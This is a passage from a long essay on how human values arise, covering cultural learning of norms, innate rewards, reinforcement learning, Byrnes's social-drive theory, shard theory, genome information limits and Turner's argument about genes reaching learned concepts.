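Her evidence for cultural learning isn't conclusive either. At about age three, Chinese children begin to favour people they have seen helping others. German children begin at about five, which suggests that upbringing affects the timing. In Western families, children whose parents use words like "must" and "should" more often also use them more often, but shared genes could explain the similarity.

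One objection to Heyes is that if norms have mattered long enough, evolution should have made the gadget innate by favouring children who needed less help to build it. She replies that even in prepared fears, evolution has only adjusted things like attention and motivation, and that learning works the same way for snakes as for flowers. Attention alone can't explain the results of Cook and Mineka's food experiment, though a difference in motivation might.

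The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heyes accepts that people are born with a bias to attend to faces and voices, and that they are innately more sensitive to social rewards than other primates. In *Don't Neglect the Middle Ground, Inspector Gadget!*, Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) defend the intermediate position that norms grow out of a more general ability to share intentions with others.

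### What would decide between them

When an adult moves an object in one way and a puppet then moves it in another, three-year-olds often object that it doesn't go like that. They may have inferred a rule, or they may just dislike the surprise, as Heyes suggests. Heyes proposes testing this by making both movements equally familiar beforehand. The protests should then weaken if the children were reacting to surprise, and continue if they are enforcing a rule.

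She also proposes first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning explains the protests, these children should object when the puppet copies the adult. This test is less clear, because a nativist could say that the rewards taught the children a new norm.

A broader test would compare what children can do with what they have had the chance to learn. Researchers could record how often adults in Berlin, Pune and a Shuar village correct their children or tell them what they must do. If children who hear more of this respond to new norms earlier, that would support Heyes's view, particularly if children randomly assigned to extra conversation about norms also responded earlier. If children respond at the same age however little they hear, norm psychology is probably innate.

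Brain scans alone won't settle whether people have innate ways of learning values from others, because the brain can use the same kind of learning for social and non-social matters in partly different places. Heyes (2023) accepts this point in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*.

### Why harmful norms can last

Whichever side is right, these ways of learning can spread harmful norms as easily as good ones. In the village example, the majority rule would work the same way if the custom were beating children instead of sharing meat. Stich (2008) similarly argues in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality* that norm psychology takes in whatever norms prevail, and that norms of cooperation are only one kind among many.

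Punishment helps keep norms in place, whatever they require. If people punish those who break a norm, and also punish those who fail to punish, even someone who privately dislikes the norm has reason to enforce it. Carruthers gives child sacrifice and female genital cutting as examples of harmful practices that societies can sustain this way.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms*, produced a mild version in the laboratory. In the usual public goods game, players pay into a shared fund that benefits the group. The researchers changed the game so that every contribution left both the contributor and the group worse off. When players could punish one another, they contributed more and so lost more. In a second experiment, most people thought not contributing was socially inappropriate, whether or not anyone could punish them.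 They had presumably brought a norm of contributing from ordinary life, where contributing usually does some good.

Competition between societies can work against harmful norms. Carruthers notes that practices that make a society more successful can gradually spread this way. But a society can succeed by treating its slaves or its neighbours badly, so success is a poor guide to whether its norms are good.

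The common-is-moral bias can also undermine a norm, good or bad, once enough people visibly break it, but it doesn't explain why the first people break it. If people were born with only conformity, prestige and norm psychology, a child who grew up among slaveholders would have no reason to object to slavery. Her objection would have to start with something else, such as distress at seeing a slave beaten.

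## Innate rewards and learned values

A child who is upset at seeing a slave beaten has had a bad experience, whatever her society thinks of slavery. If she didn't learn to be upset by such things, her distress is an innate negative reward. But this distress isn't yet a value. To object to slavery, she would have to come to care about more than the beating she saw. Research on reinforcement suggests how a reward for one thing can produce a value for another.

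### How value spreads from a reward

Psychologists call a reward primary if an animal finds it rewarding without learning to, and secondary if the animal learned to like it because it predicted something good. For Rescorla's pigeons, grain was a primary reward and the tone a secondary one. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) draws the same distinction in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much of a numerical reward as it can. The program also learns to predict how much reward each situation will lead to, and things that predict reward then work as secondary rewards.

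Suppose a girl's mother smiles whenever the girl shares a biscuit with her brother. The girl was born liking smiles but doesn't care about sharing, and at first she shares only because her mother asks. Her brother reaches for the biscuit, she gives him half, and her mother smiles. In temporal difference learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, the girl attaches a value to each moment and moves it towards the value of whatever comes next. The table shows what happens if a smile is worth 1 and she moves each value halfway each time.

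| Episode | Value of her brother reaching | Value of giving him half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

In the first episode, only giving gains value, because it comes just before the smile. After that, her brother's reaching hand gains value too, because it leads to giving, which she has begun to like. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, except that the outcome she learns from can itself be something she has learned to value.

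Some brain cells in monkeys and rodents behave much as this method predicts. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* describes experiments in which dopamine neurons in the midbrain responded to unexpected sips of juice or pieces of apple. When a tone or light regularly came before the reward, the neurons responded less to the reward and more to the signal. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, these neurons become more active when a reward is better than predicted, don't respond when it is fully predicted, and become less active when it is worse than predicted. Most of this evidence comes from food and drink, so applying it to sharing is an extrapolation.

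The numbers in the table are predictions of smiles, but the girl doesn't need to think about smiles when she shares, because giving feels good to her. She differs from a girl who works out that sharing will make her mother smile, and who would keep the whole biscuit once her mother left the room.

### When the smiles stop

The same rule can also lower a learned value. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that when an outcome is worse than expected, the error signal lowers the value of whatever came before it. If the mother stops smiling, five more episodes bring the value of giving down from 0.94 to 0.03. So simple reinforcement is a better explanation of how the girl comes to like sharing than of why she would still share as an adult. Perhaps she keeps sharing because smiles still come often enough, or because she unlearns more slowly than she learned. Another reward, such as her brother's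 delight, might also replace the smiles once they have got her started.

*Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* reports that shortly after children begin to share, they are happier giving treats away than getting them. They were also happier giving treats to a puppet than watching the experimenter do it. The puppet's enthusiasm made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were just catching its good mood. These results don't show that the pleasure of giving is innate, because they would also be expected if the reward had already moved from a parent's smile to the act of giving, as the dopamine response moves from juice to a tone that predicts it.

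Whether praise starts the process is hard to establish. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which most 18-month-olds helped an adult with at least one task, such as fetching something that had rolled out of reach, without any praise or reward. Rewarding toddlers for helping made them less helpful, which counts against the view that they help in order to be rewarded. But children who get no praise in the laboratory may have been praised often at home. Parents in *Happily Unhelpful* ranked praise among the main motives for their children's helping, and many praised even help that made more work for them. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* also reports a correlation between encouragement and praise early in the second year and early helping, but parents may praise more because their children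 help more.

### Two subsystems in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a more detailed theory of where social rewards come from. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint of an essay he first posted in 2024, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with random settings and acquires all its knowledge during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. These circuits produce reflexes and the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

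Byrnes uses "reward" to mean a signal in the brain. Eating cheese produces reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't a reward. In *Social drives 1* he calls the circuits that produce these signals innate drives. A desire is a learned idea that came to seem good as an end in itself because it was active just before a reward. He thinks a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward, so he needs to explain why people keep caring about things that nobody is currently rewarding.

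Byrnes answers that people can get a reward just by thinking. He proposes that the brain also learns to predict its own innate reactions, and that these predictions can set off the reactions. Believing that a spider is nearby then feels bad even when the spider is out of sight. If the bad feeling came only while the spider was in view, a person could feel better by shutting her eyes, and would learn to do that instead of leaving the room. In the same way, the girl could get a small reward from imagining her mother's smile while her mother is at work. Byrnes also suggests that the brain can stop updating its predictions while a person is only imagining something. If so, the imagined smile wouldn't lose its effect just because no real one followed.

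Byrnes is most confident about the division into two subsystems, the innate detectors for things like spiders and other people, and the predictors that extend their reach, all of which he calls "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about his account of how the brain uses attention to control what the predictors learn, and of how it picks up what someone else is feeling. His account of the social drives built from these parts is "much more new and speculative", and he expects it to be oversimplified at best.

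Others are less certain of even the basic division. If the cortex learns everything from scratch, Spelke's core systems must either lie outside it or not be innate. A researcher who finds the theory promising describes it in the magazine Asterisk as "far from validated in its details". The article cites a finding that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the brain's specific innate instructions were there. It also describes how young songbirds learn to sing. A bird stores a memory of an older bird's song, and dopamine neurons in its brain respond to how closely each note it sings matches the memory. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So a brain can generate rewards by comparing its own behaviour with something it has learned, without an external reward such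 as food. This supports the general idea of an internal training signal, but not the particular social drives that Byrnes proposes.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes suggests that a single circuit produces much of human social motivation. It responds when a person notices that someone else seems pleased or displeased. The other person's pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure unpleasant if she sees them as a friend, and the reverse if she sees them as an enemy. The response is stronger when the encounter matters more to her, for example with a boss rather than a neighbour. In *Social drives 1* he divides the resulting rewards into four kinds, according to whether she sees the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about her.

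| | The other person isn't thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: she wants them to be happy | Approval reward: she wants them to like and admire her |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: she wants them to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes uses sympathy reward to explain compassion, schadenfreude reward to explain spite, and approval reward to explain why people seek status and follow norms. He thinks approval reward needs no extra circuit, because people's strongest reactions to someone's feelings often come just after that person has looked at them or spoken to them. They therefore learn to want the other person to feel pleased about them in particular.

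Some evidence suggests that rats have similar rewards. Kamin's rats learned very little about a signal added to one they already knew, but *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* reports that rats did learn about such a signal when it came with a reward for their partner. Byrnes cites another study, in which rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. But he points out that a rat may just like the sound a happy rat makes. The reward would then be for a certain squeak, and the rat would care about other rats' happiness only as far as it had learned to.

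Sympathy reward could give a slaveholder's child a reason to object to slavery, but it also gives her a reason to ignore it. If a slave's suffering makes her feel bad, she can help him, but she can also leave, think about something else, or persuade herself that he is an enemy, hardly a person, or happier than he seems. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people stay and pay attention than why they turn away. He thinks they stay partly because of approval reward, since people like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

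Approval reward is also an alternative to Sripada and Stich's norm psychology. In their theory, a girl waits for her grandmother to start eating because she has stored a rule, whereas in Byrnes's she waits because she wants certain people to think well of her. She can want this even when she is alone, because imagining their approval is rewarding. If Byrnes is right, she should adopt the norms of people she admires and ignore those of people she looks down on, as teenagers often seem to do.

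It is less clear that approval explains why people punish others for breaking norms. Punishing a cousin for eating early wins approval only if people already admire those who punish, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replies that people first get angry with others for selfish reasons, as when a sister's wish for sushi threatens their plan to have pizza. Everyone then learns that anger at an act is a sign of disliking it, so people can show they share a friend's values by getting angry on the friend's behalf. This is plausible, but it depends on how a friend comes to count as an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't worked out.

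### Psychopathy as a test

Byrnes suggests that psychopathy comes from low physiological arousal, meaning the body reacts weakly to events. In his model, arousal multiplies the output of the social circuit, so people with psychopathy should get little reward from sympathy, approval or spite. Hunger and other drives that don't depend on the circuit should be normal.

*Inverted Social Reward* (Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues, 2014) reports data that bear on this, though the study wasn't designed to test Byrnes's theory. In it, 505 people answered online questionnaires about their psychopathic traits, such as manipulativeness and lack of empathy, and about which social experiences they enjoy. People with more psychopathic traits got less enjoyment from being kind and fair (a correlation of −0.45), as Byrnes would expect. But they enjoyed admiration about as much as anyone else (0.05), and got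 much more enjoyment than others from being cruel (0.70). In a second sample of 110 men, the link with kindness was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.19), but the link with cruelty was still strong (0.58).

The men also did a task in which they pressed a key quickly to earn points, shown with either a pound sign or Facebook's "Like" symbol. The more manipulative men responded faster to the "Like" symbol relative to the pound sign. This is weak evidence about approval, because the points were worth nothing and neither reaction time on its own was reliably related to manipulativeness, but it doesn't suggest that approval matters less to manipulative people.

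So of Byrnes's three predictions, only the one about sympathy fits. He could say that enjoying cruelty is a separate matter, since he also proposes a drive to feel feared, and Foulkes and colleagues don't know whether people enjoy the pain they cause or the power. The very high correlation with cruelty may also be partly because both questionnaires include questions about callousness.

The wish for admiration is harder to explain away. Byrnes does allow it to differ in strength from compassion. Someone who hardly reacts to a person at the edge of her vision, but reacts strongly to eye contact, would end up wanting admiration more than she feels compassion. That could describe the people in these samples, but it differs from the claim that all their social rewards are weak. This explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, unless someone measures how strongly people react to each kind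 of encounter and predicts in advance which rewards they will care about.

None of these participants was chosen for having a diagnosis. Psychopathic traits vary by degree in the general population, but patients or prisoners with extreme scores might show the general weakness that Byrnes expects. Testing his theory of psychopathy would require a study that measures arousal directly in such people. For now, the evidence suggests that psychopathy does more to change which social rewards people enjoy than to weaken them all.

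### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a more general account of how rewards produce values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it with the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the result a shard, an influence on decisions that certain contexts activate. In their view, a person's values are a large collection of shards.

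The girl with the biscuit might therefore acquire a tendency to share with her brother at the table when her mother is there. If her friends at nursery are also pleased when she shares, the tendency may broaden, or she may form a separate one. The theory predicts that at first she will share in some situations but not others, and that an adult who is generous to colleagues may be stingy with waiters.

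Pope and Turner also argue that reward shapes what people want but is not itself the thing they want. The girl cares about her brother and the biscuit because the reward system strengthened her thoughts about them. If someone offered her a pill that would produce the same reward signal while her brother went hungry, nothing in her history would have led her to want it. Most people don't devote their lives to getting as much pleasure as they can. A shard can even work against future rewards, as when someone who cares about her health avoids the sweet shop to avoid temptation. This is another reason a value might outlast the reward that produced it, since a person can keep away from experiences that would change her. Byrnes would reply that a desire which stops predicting reward will fade if she keeps acting on it.

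The essay *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. It concludes that the theory describes conditioning well but leaves out much other learning. People can override what they have learned from reward by thinking about their goals, though not reliably. They also get many of their long-term aims from what others tell them or do. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment by Albert Bandura in which children watched a film of someone attacking a doll. Compared with children who had seen no film, those who then saw the attacker rewarded were more aggressive towards the doll, and those who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. None of the children had been rewarded for aggression. Pope and Turner could say that watching someone else's reward is itself rewarding, but that adds a social reward to the theory.

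The essay also objects that a dog brought up with the same experiences as a child would have quite different values. Different innate rewards could explain some of this difference, but they can't explain why Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers, since any negative reward from seeing another monkey's terror was the same for both groups. So at least some values depend on a learning bias as well as on rewards and a general way of learning from them.

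### Why evolution might reward things other than fitness

Some theories trace rewards to set points, such as a level of nourishment that the body tries to maintain. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that such theories still need an evolutionary explanation for the set points. Singh and colleagues showed in simulations why other rewards can work better than simply rewarding animals for whatever raises their fitness, meaning their success in surviving and reproducing.

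Their simulated agents lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating directly raised an agent's fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the agents based on whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty, and measured how much each agent ate over a life of 75,000 steps.

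The best reward system included a small penalty for thirst. An agent that was hungry and thirsty got −0.05 at each step, and one that was only hungry got −0.01. Every system that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents that were rewarded too much for not being thirsty spent their time drinking and didn't eat enough. With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating should also discover that it has to drink, but a direct penalty for thirst means it doesn't have to.

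In another simulation, food was hidden in two boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward system made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent their early life opening empty boxes, which would have looked like play to an observer. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it.

The best rewards reflected what was the same in every environment, such as the need for water or the fact that food came in boxes. Each agent learned what varied, such as which corner the water was in. If human societies are like these environments, evolution might favour a reward for approval over a built-in rule about sharing meat, because people everywhere have depended on companions but what pleases companions differs from place to place. Built-in preferences have the advantage where a first mistake can be fatal, as in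 Lindström and colleagues' simulations.

The simulations show only what evolution could favour. Singh and colleagues tested every reward system on a list instead of letting rewards evolve, and they chose in advance what rewards could depend on, such as hunger, thirst and boxes. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses a more natural process, in which each agent inherits its rewards from a parent, and its age and energy affect whether it reproduces or dies. Neither study includes anything like sympathy, so the case for social rewards rests on analogy.

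### Is an innate reward just innate content?

Innate content is an unlearned evaluation, such as a baby's unlearned liking for sweetness. Every innate reward therefore contains some innate content, at least about the outcome that triggers it. Unlike a built-in preference, however, a reward can't guide a choice until the animal has experienced it, so a baby who has never tasted sugar has no reason to reach for the sugar bowl. A reward's influence also lasts, whereas the effect of a built-in starting value fades under the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

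Innate rewards differ greatly in how much of the final value they already contain. Sweetness contains very little, because the tongue can detect it but a child has to learn which foods are sweet, where to find them and who will give them to her. She may come to love a particular bakery or her grandmother's visits, though nothing about bakeries or grandmothers was built in. The taste presumably evolved because it led to nourishment, but no concern for nourishment was built in either, since sweeteners with no calories are also pleasant.

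A reward for other people's pleasure has much more innate content. The girl still has to learn what her brother likes, how to get it for him and which people to treat as friends, but not that his pleasure is good. A reward for smiles would fall somewhere between the two. She would care about pleasing him only insofar as it made him smile, and a polite smile might satisfy her as much as his actual pleasure. Researchers could tell these rewards apart by testing whether a young child will work to please someone whose face she can't see. A reward for pleasure itself would also require the girl's brain to recognise how someone else feels, which is much harder than detecting sugar.

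Such a reward differs from an innate concern for others, though the two may seem the same once a girl can tell how her brother feels. The reward alone doesn't determine what she will come to value. If his crying makes her feel bad, she could learn to comfort him or to leave the room, since either would make her feel better. An innate concern for him would favour comforting from the start. With only the reward, what she learns depends on what she tries first, how well it works, and whether anyone stops her from leaving.

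## What a genome can specify

For a child to find other people's pleasure rewarding, she needs a circuit that responds when she recognises that someone is pleased, and genes would have to build much of it before she has met anyone. The genome might hold too little information to build circuits for values like this. Even if it holds enough, genes might have no way to connect the circuits to ideas the child hasn't learned yet.

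### How much information a genome holds

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compares how much information the human genome can hold with how much it would take to list every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters worth 2 bits each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections (synapses) to other neurons. Identifying the neuron at the other end of a connection takes about 37 bits, so listing all 100 trillion connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

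Figures from Zador and from *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) show that the worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem.

| | Worm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 100 billion |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | about 100 trillion |
| Most the genome can hold | 200 million bits | 6 billion bits |
| Needed to list every connection | about 90,000 bits | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits |

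Zador concludes that the genome of an animal with a large brain must contain rules for wiring neurons instead of a list of connections. A rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, for example, would wire a grid of any size. Other rules can evidently produce quite specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

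Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial neural networks to test how much skill a short set of rules can encode. One network, with about 600,000 connections, learned to recognise handwritten digits. A second, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, represented the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network, fitted the small one to the result, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle. The rebuilt network eventually recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with 10% for a network with random connections and about 98% for a fully trained one.

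The team also tried colour photographs, compressing the network 92-fold. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports that the rebuilt network started at 76% correct but then improved no faster than an ordinary network trained to the same accuracy. In terms of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the artificial genome raised the starting V but did not change the learning rate.

The small network copied connections that the large one had acquired by training, but real genes can't do this, because children don't inherit what their parents learned. A genome would also need 600,000-fold compression, far more than the greatest compression that worked well, which was about 3,500-fold for a video game.

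But a few values would take up very little space. Suppose genes created a value by connecting one neuron that detects something to one that triggers a reward. Specifying both neurons would take 74 bits, so a thousand such links would take 74,000 bits, about one part in 80,000 of the genome. Building the detectors would take more space, and real genes don't specify neurons one at a time. Still, a genome too small to list every connection could have room for a few hundred values. The calculation assumes, though, that the neuron to connect to is in a known place.

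### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, who had proposed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argued that for most of what people care about, there is no known place. His argument runs as follows:

1. People learn abstract concepts, such as death and family, during their lives.
2. These concepts form at no predictable place in the brain.
3. Genes can't wire a circuit to a place that isn't predictable.
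4. Therefore, genes can't build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise, so they can't directly reward or punish that thought.

Turner took the idea from a problem in AI research. Suppose someone wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but nobody can say in advance which parts of its network will represent them, or how. So nobody can write a program beforehand that finds the concept and rewards the AI for thinking about trees. Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to genes and a child's concepts of family, status, cheating and power.

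He makes an exception for things the senses can detect. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in everyone, so genes could wire them to a circuit that responds to cute faces and produces a reward. He also accepts that genes affect abstract values indirectly. Mathematical ability is partly heritable, but evolution is unlikely to have built in any mathematics. Genes may instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. So evidence that a value is heritable, even from twins raised apart, wouldn't refute his argument.

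If Turner is right, people could have innate content about sweetness or faces but not about death or betrayal. He sets out the alternatives as a trilemma, in which at least one of these must be true:

- Genes have solved the problem of reaching learned concepts, and AI developers could solve it too.
- Genes have solved it in a way that AI developers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly reach the vast majority of the concepts people care about.

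Turner believes the last. The difference between the first two doesn't matter for the origin of human values, because in both cases genes could attach a reward to an abstract idea.

### Are concepts learned, and where do they form?

Turner thinks the cortex probably starts out with random connections. Byrnes agrees, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites his rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's *A new model for neural circuit formation* describes a different view, proposed by Dániel Barabási, André Ferreira Castro and Florian Engert. In their model, development forms circuits that give an animal innate understanding, and learning then updates it. They point out that many animals can solve complex problems just after birth.

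Spelke's core system for agents could be a circuit of this kind. If it exists, genes could attach a reward to the idea that someone has got what they wanted, because a child wouldn't have to learn that idea first. Turner's first premise is therefore more plausible for death than for goals. Nobody has proposed a core system for death, and adults often have to explain to children that death isn't a long sleep.

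Even learned concepts might form in the same place in everyone. The visual cortex learns to detect edges, a neighbouring area combines edges into shapes, and perhaps the concept of a person always forms at a fixed distance from both. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. If their concept of a person forms somewhere else, a circuit wired to the usual place would not detect it, and they would presumably care less about other people. They don't, so he concludes that such a circuit either doesn't exist or isn't important.

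This is a good argument against a circuit that depends on one fixed location, but it is weaker than it looks because a difference in brain areas doesn't show where the concept of a person forms. Genes might also use different routes to the same concept, such as voices and touch.

Some evidence suggests that the brain's layout is regular. Zador notes that humans and other primates have an area of cortex devoted to faces, and that people who lose it have lasting trouble with faces. In 2026 a team led by Koike compared gene activity at the two ends of nerve fibres in the mouse brain. According to PsyPost's *New computational tool decodes the molecular rules of brain connectivity*, they found gradients of gene activity that predicted with high accuracy which regions connect. Scientific Frontline's *A Gene-Encoded Blueprint Tells Growing Neurons Which Brain Regions to Connect With* (2026) presents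 this as evidence that genetic designs guide the wiring of the whole brain. But a map of regions is coarse. Even if everyone recognises faces in the same region, the neurons that come to represent a girl's grandmother could be anywhere within it.

Turner's estimate of the probability that genes can reach such concepts began at under 4% and rose to 8% after he talked to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because he had read about Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate, and Lehrman cited evidence that it develops from movements inside the egg. Lehrman's criticism seems a poor reason to lower the estimate, because he was asking what the word "innate" explains, not whether genes can reach a learned concept.

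In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30% because of an AI training method he had helped develop. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model so that what it learned from predicting the word "California" could affect only one chosen number in certain layers. Afterwards, that number was also associated with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers hadn't treated specially. So a trainer who can label a few examples, and control where the network learns from them, can make a broader concept form in a chosen place. Turner thinks a brain could do something similar if an innate detector picked out the examples, but he doesn't know whether brains do.

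### Goals that start in the body

The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Turner ignores what evolution built before the cortex existed. Animals with very simple nervous systems, and organisms with none, seek food and avoid danger. Bodies track states such as energy and injury, and the brain senses these through interoception, the perception of the body's internal state. Kulveit argues that the cortex learns partly by predicting these bodily signals, so its concepts are tied to them from the start. On his account, genes don't have to find the concept of danger, because it forms around a bodily reaction that genes already control.

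Hunger is an example of how genes could shape values. In Kulveit's account, genes fix an expectation of not being hungry, and the brain acts to make it come true. By trying to stay fed, a child learns about kitchens, shops and grandmothers who bake, and comes to care about them.

Some social needs may work this way too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reports that two opposing types of neuron in the hypothalamus regulate a mouse's drive for company like a thermostat, and that soft touch affects one type. A lonely mouse could therefore learn to value whatever leads to touch without caring about its companion's welfare.

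Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older systems, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract ideas. Kulveit answered that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old bodily fear reactions. It does, but ordinary learning would produce the same reactions in anyone who knows what weapons do. The two disagree partly about what counts as direct access, and Kulveit says it is unclear whether his mechanism counts. The mechanism best explains how people come to care about things that affect their own bodies. Love for one's family is harder to explain, because a brother's broken arm doesn't change the state of his sister's body unless something in her brain already links them.

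### What imprinting shows

Jacob Cannell, another critic, thinks a crude innate detector can train a better, learned one. The innate detector only has to respond to its target more than to anything else around at the time, and the learned detector can then take over. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) makes a similar suggestion about how babies learn to recognise hands. An innate detector could use rough clues about how hands look or behave to pick out likely examples, and another part of the brain would learn from those examples what hands are really like.

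Cannell's best example is filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow its mother. He suggests that chicks start out preferring any large moving thing that stays nearby. In nature this is almost always the mother. The chick then learns what she looks like and afterwards follows only her.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how a gosling's brain might do this, though he hasn't studied the research on imprinting closely. Goslings imprint during a sensitive period between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In his sketch, whenever the innate detector responds during this period, it sends a training signal to a learning circuit, which learns to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. Then the training signal stops for good. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this would be a learning rate that is high for three hours and zero from then on, so later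 experience couldn't change what the circuit had learned.

The learning circuit is in a fixed place, even though what it learns differs for every gosling. Genes can therefore connect the circuit's output to a reward for being near the mother without containing any description of her. Imprinting would then combine all three kinds of prior. The preference for large moving things is innate content, the readiness to learn at a certain age is a learning bias, and being near the mother is an innate reward.

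Young birds' mistakes support this account. Goslings separated from their mother will imprint on other animals, or even on boots and boxes. They wouldn't do that if they hatched with a detailed picture of a goose. The account also predicts that a box can fool a gosling during the sensitive period, but not once the gosling has imprinted on its mother.

Turner doesn't think imprinting refutes him, because a gosling can see its mother and he had already made an exception for things the senses detect. That is fair, but imprinting does show that an animal can learn what something looks like and still have the result available at a location in the brain that the genome can specify. It remains unclear how many human concerns come with a cue that a crude detector could use.

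A genome could give the brain several ways to recognize family. The brain could store the faces it saw most often in infancy, or use growing up together as a sign of kinship. Either method would mistake adoptive parents for kin, which fits the fact that adopted children love the parents who raise them. Cannell thinks even jealousy could develop in two steps. Innate detectors would first help a person learn whom she is attracted to, and she would then pay close attention to that person. Other detectors, for smiles, gaze and touch, would help her learn to recognize when that person is attracted to someone else.

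Turner challenged his critics to name a clue that reliably shows someone is being cheated. He couldn't think of one himself. A cheat may smile and speak kindly, and the victim may not find out until weeks later, from a bank statement. An innate detector for angry faces or loud voices would miss most such cheating. If people have an innate concern about cheating, it probably depends on something that happens after they understand they have been cheated, such as their own anger or the cheat's evident pleasure.

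### Byrnes's four ingredients

Byrnes tries to explain how genes could produce a concern for something that has no fixed appearance. He calls this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. A person's concepts are like millions of unlabelled entries in a database, and the brain has to connect a few of them to the right innate reactions. A girl feels hurt when a friend's remark about politics implies that she is stupid, though no gene could contain anything about the friend, politics or the remark. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, whose third version appeared in May 2026, proposes four ingredients that together could make the connection.

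The simplest thing a genome can specify is a set of sensory heuristics, which are crude innate detectors in the brainstem for things like scuttling movements, faces and voices. They make mistakes. For example, a spider detector may respond to a centipede and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. Byrnes proposes that the detectors for people all trigger the same signal, which means roughly "I am thinking of a person".

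He adds short-term predictors, circuits mainly in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum that let a person react to a spider she only imagines. Each predictor is in a fixed place, but it can learn from a concept wherever that concept forms. This avoids Turner's third premise, because genes only have to wire up the predictor. The person signal can then activate when a girl is just thinking about her brother.

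Predictors could easily learn the wrong thing. If a girl is daydreaming about a song when a spider runs across the wall, a predictor might link the song with fear. Byrnes therefore thinks the brainstem also controls attention and the rate of learning. The spider detector forces her to attend to what she sees, and the predictor learns only while she is attending to it.

A reader asked Byrnes why someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that she does learn a very slight fear of them, which later experience with harmless bikes erases, and that seeing five spiders on five bikes in different places would produce a noticeable fear. But repetition isn't always enough. Cook and Mineka's monkeys saw another monkey show terror of flowers in 12 sessions and never came to fear flowers. Byrnes could answer that snakes, unlike flowers, set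 off an innate detector, but then the detector would explain much of what he attributes to attention.

The last ingredient is a brief empathetic simulation, which is how Byrnes thinks the brain gets information about someone else's feelings. For a girl who sees her brother smile, it would work like this:

1. She has already learned a concept of pleasure from her own bodily feelings, and has learned that pleasure goes with smiling.
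2. While she was attending to her own feelings, a predictor learned that the concept of pleasure goes with her brain's innate pleasure signal.
3. When she notices her brother, the person signal briefly turns her attention away from her own body. Her concept of pleasure no longer has to match how she feels, so his smile can activate it.
4. The predictor responds as if she were pleased. Because the person signal is on, the innate circuits treat this as news about him.
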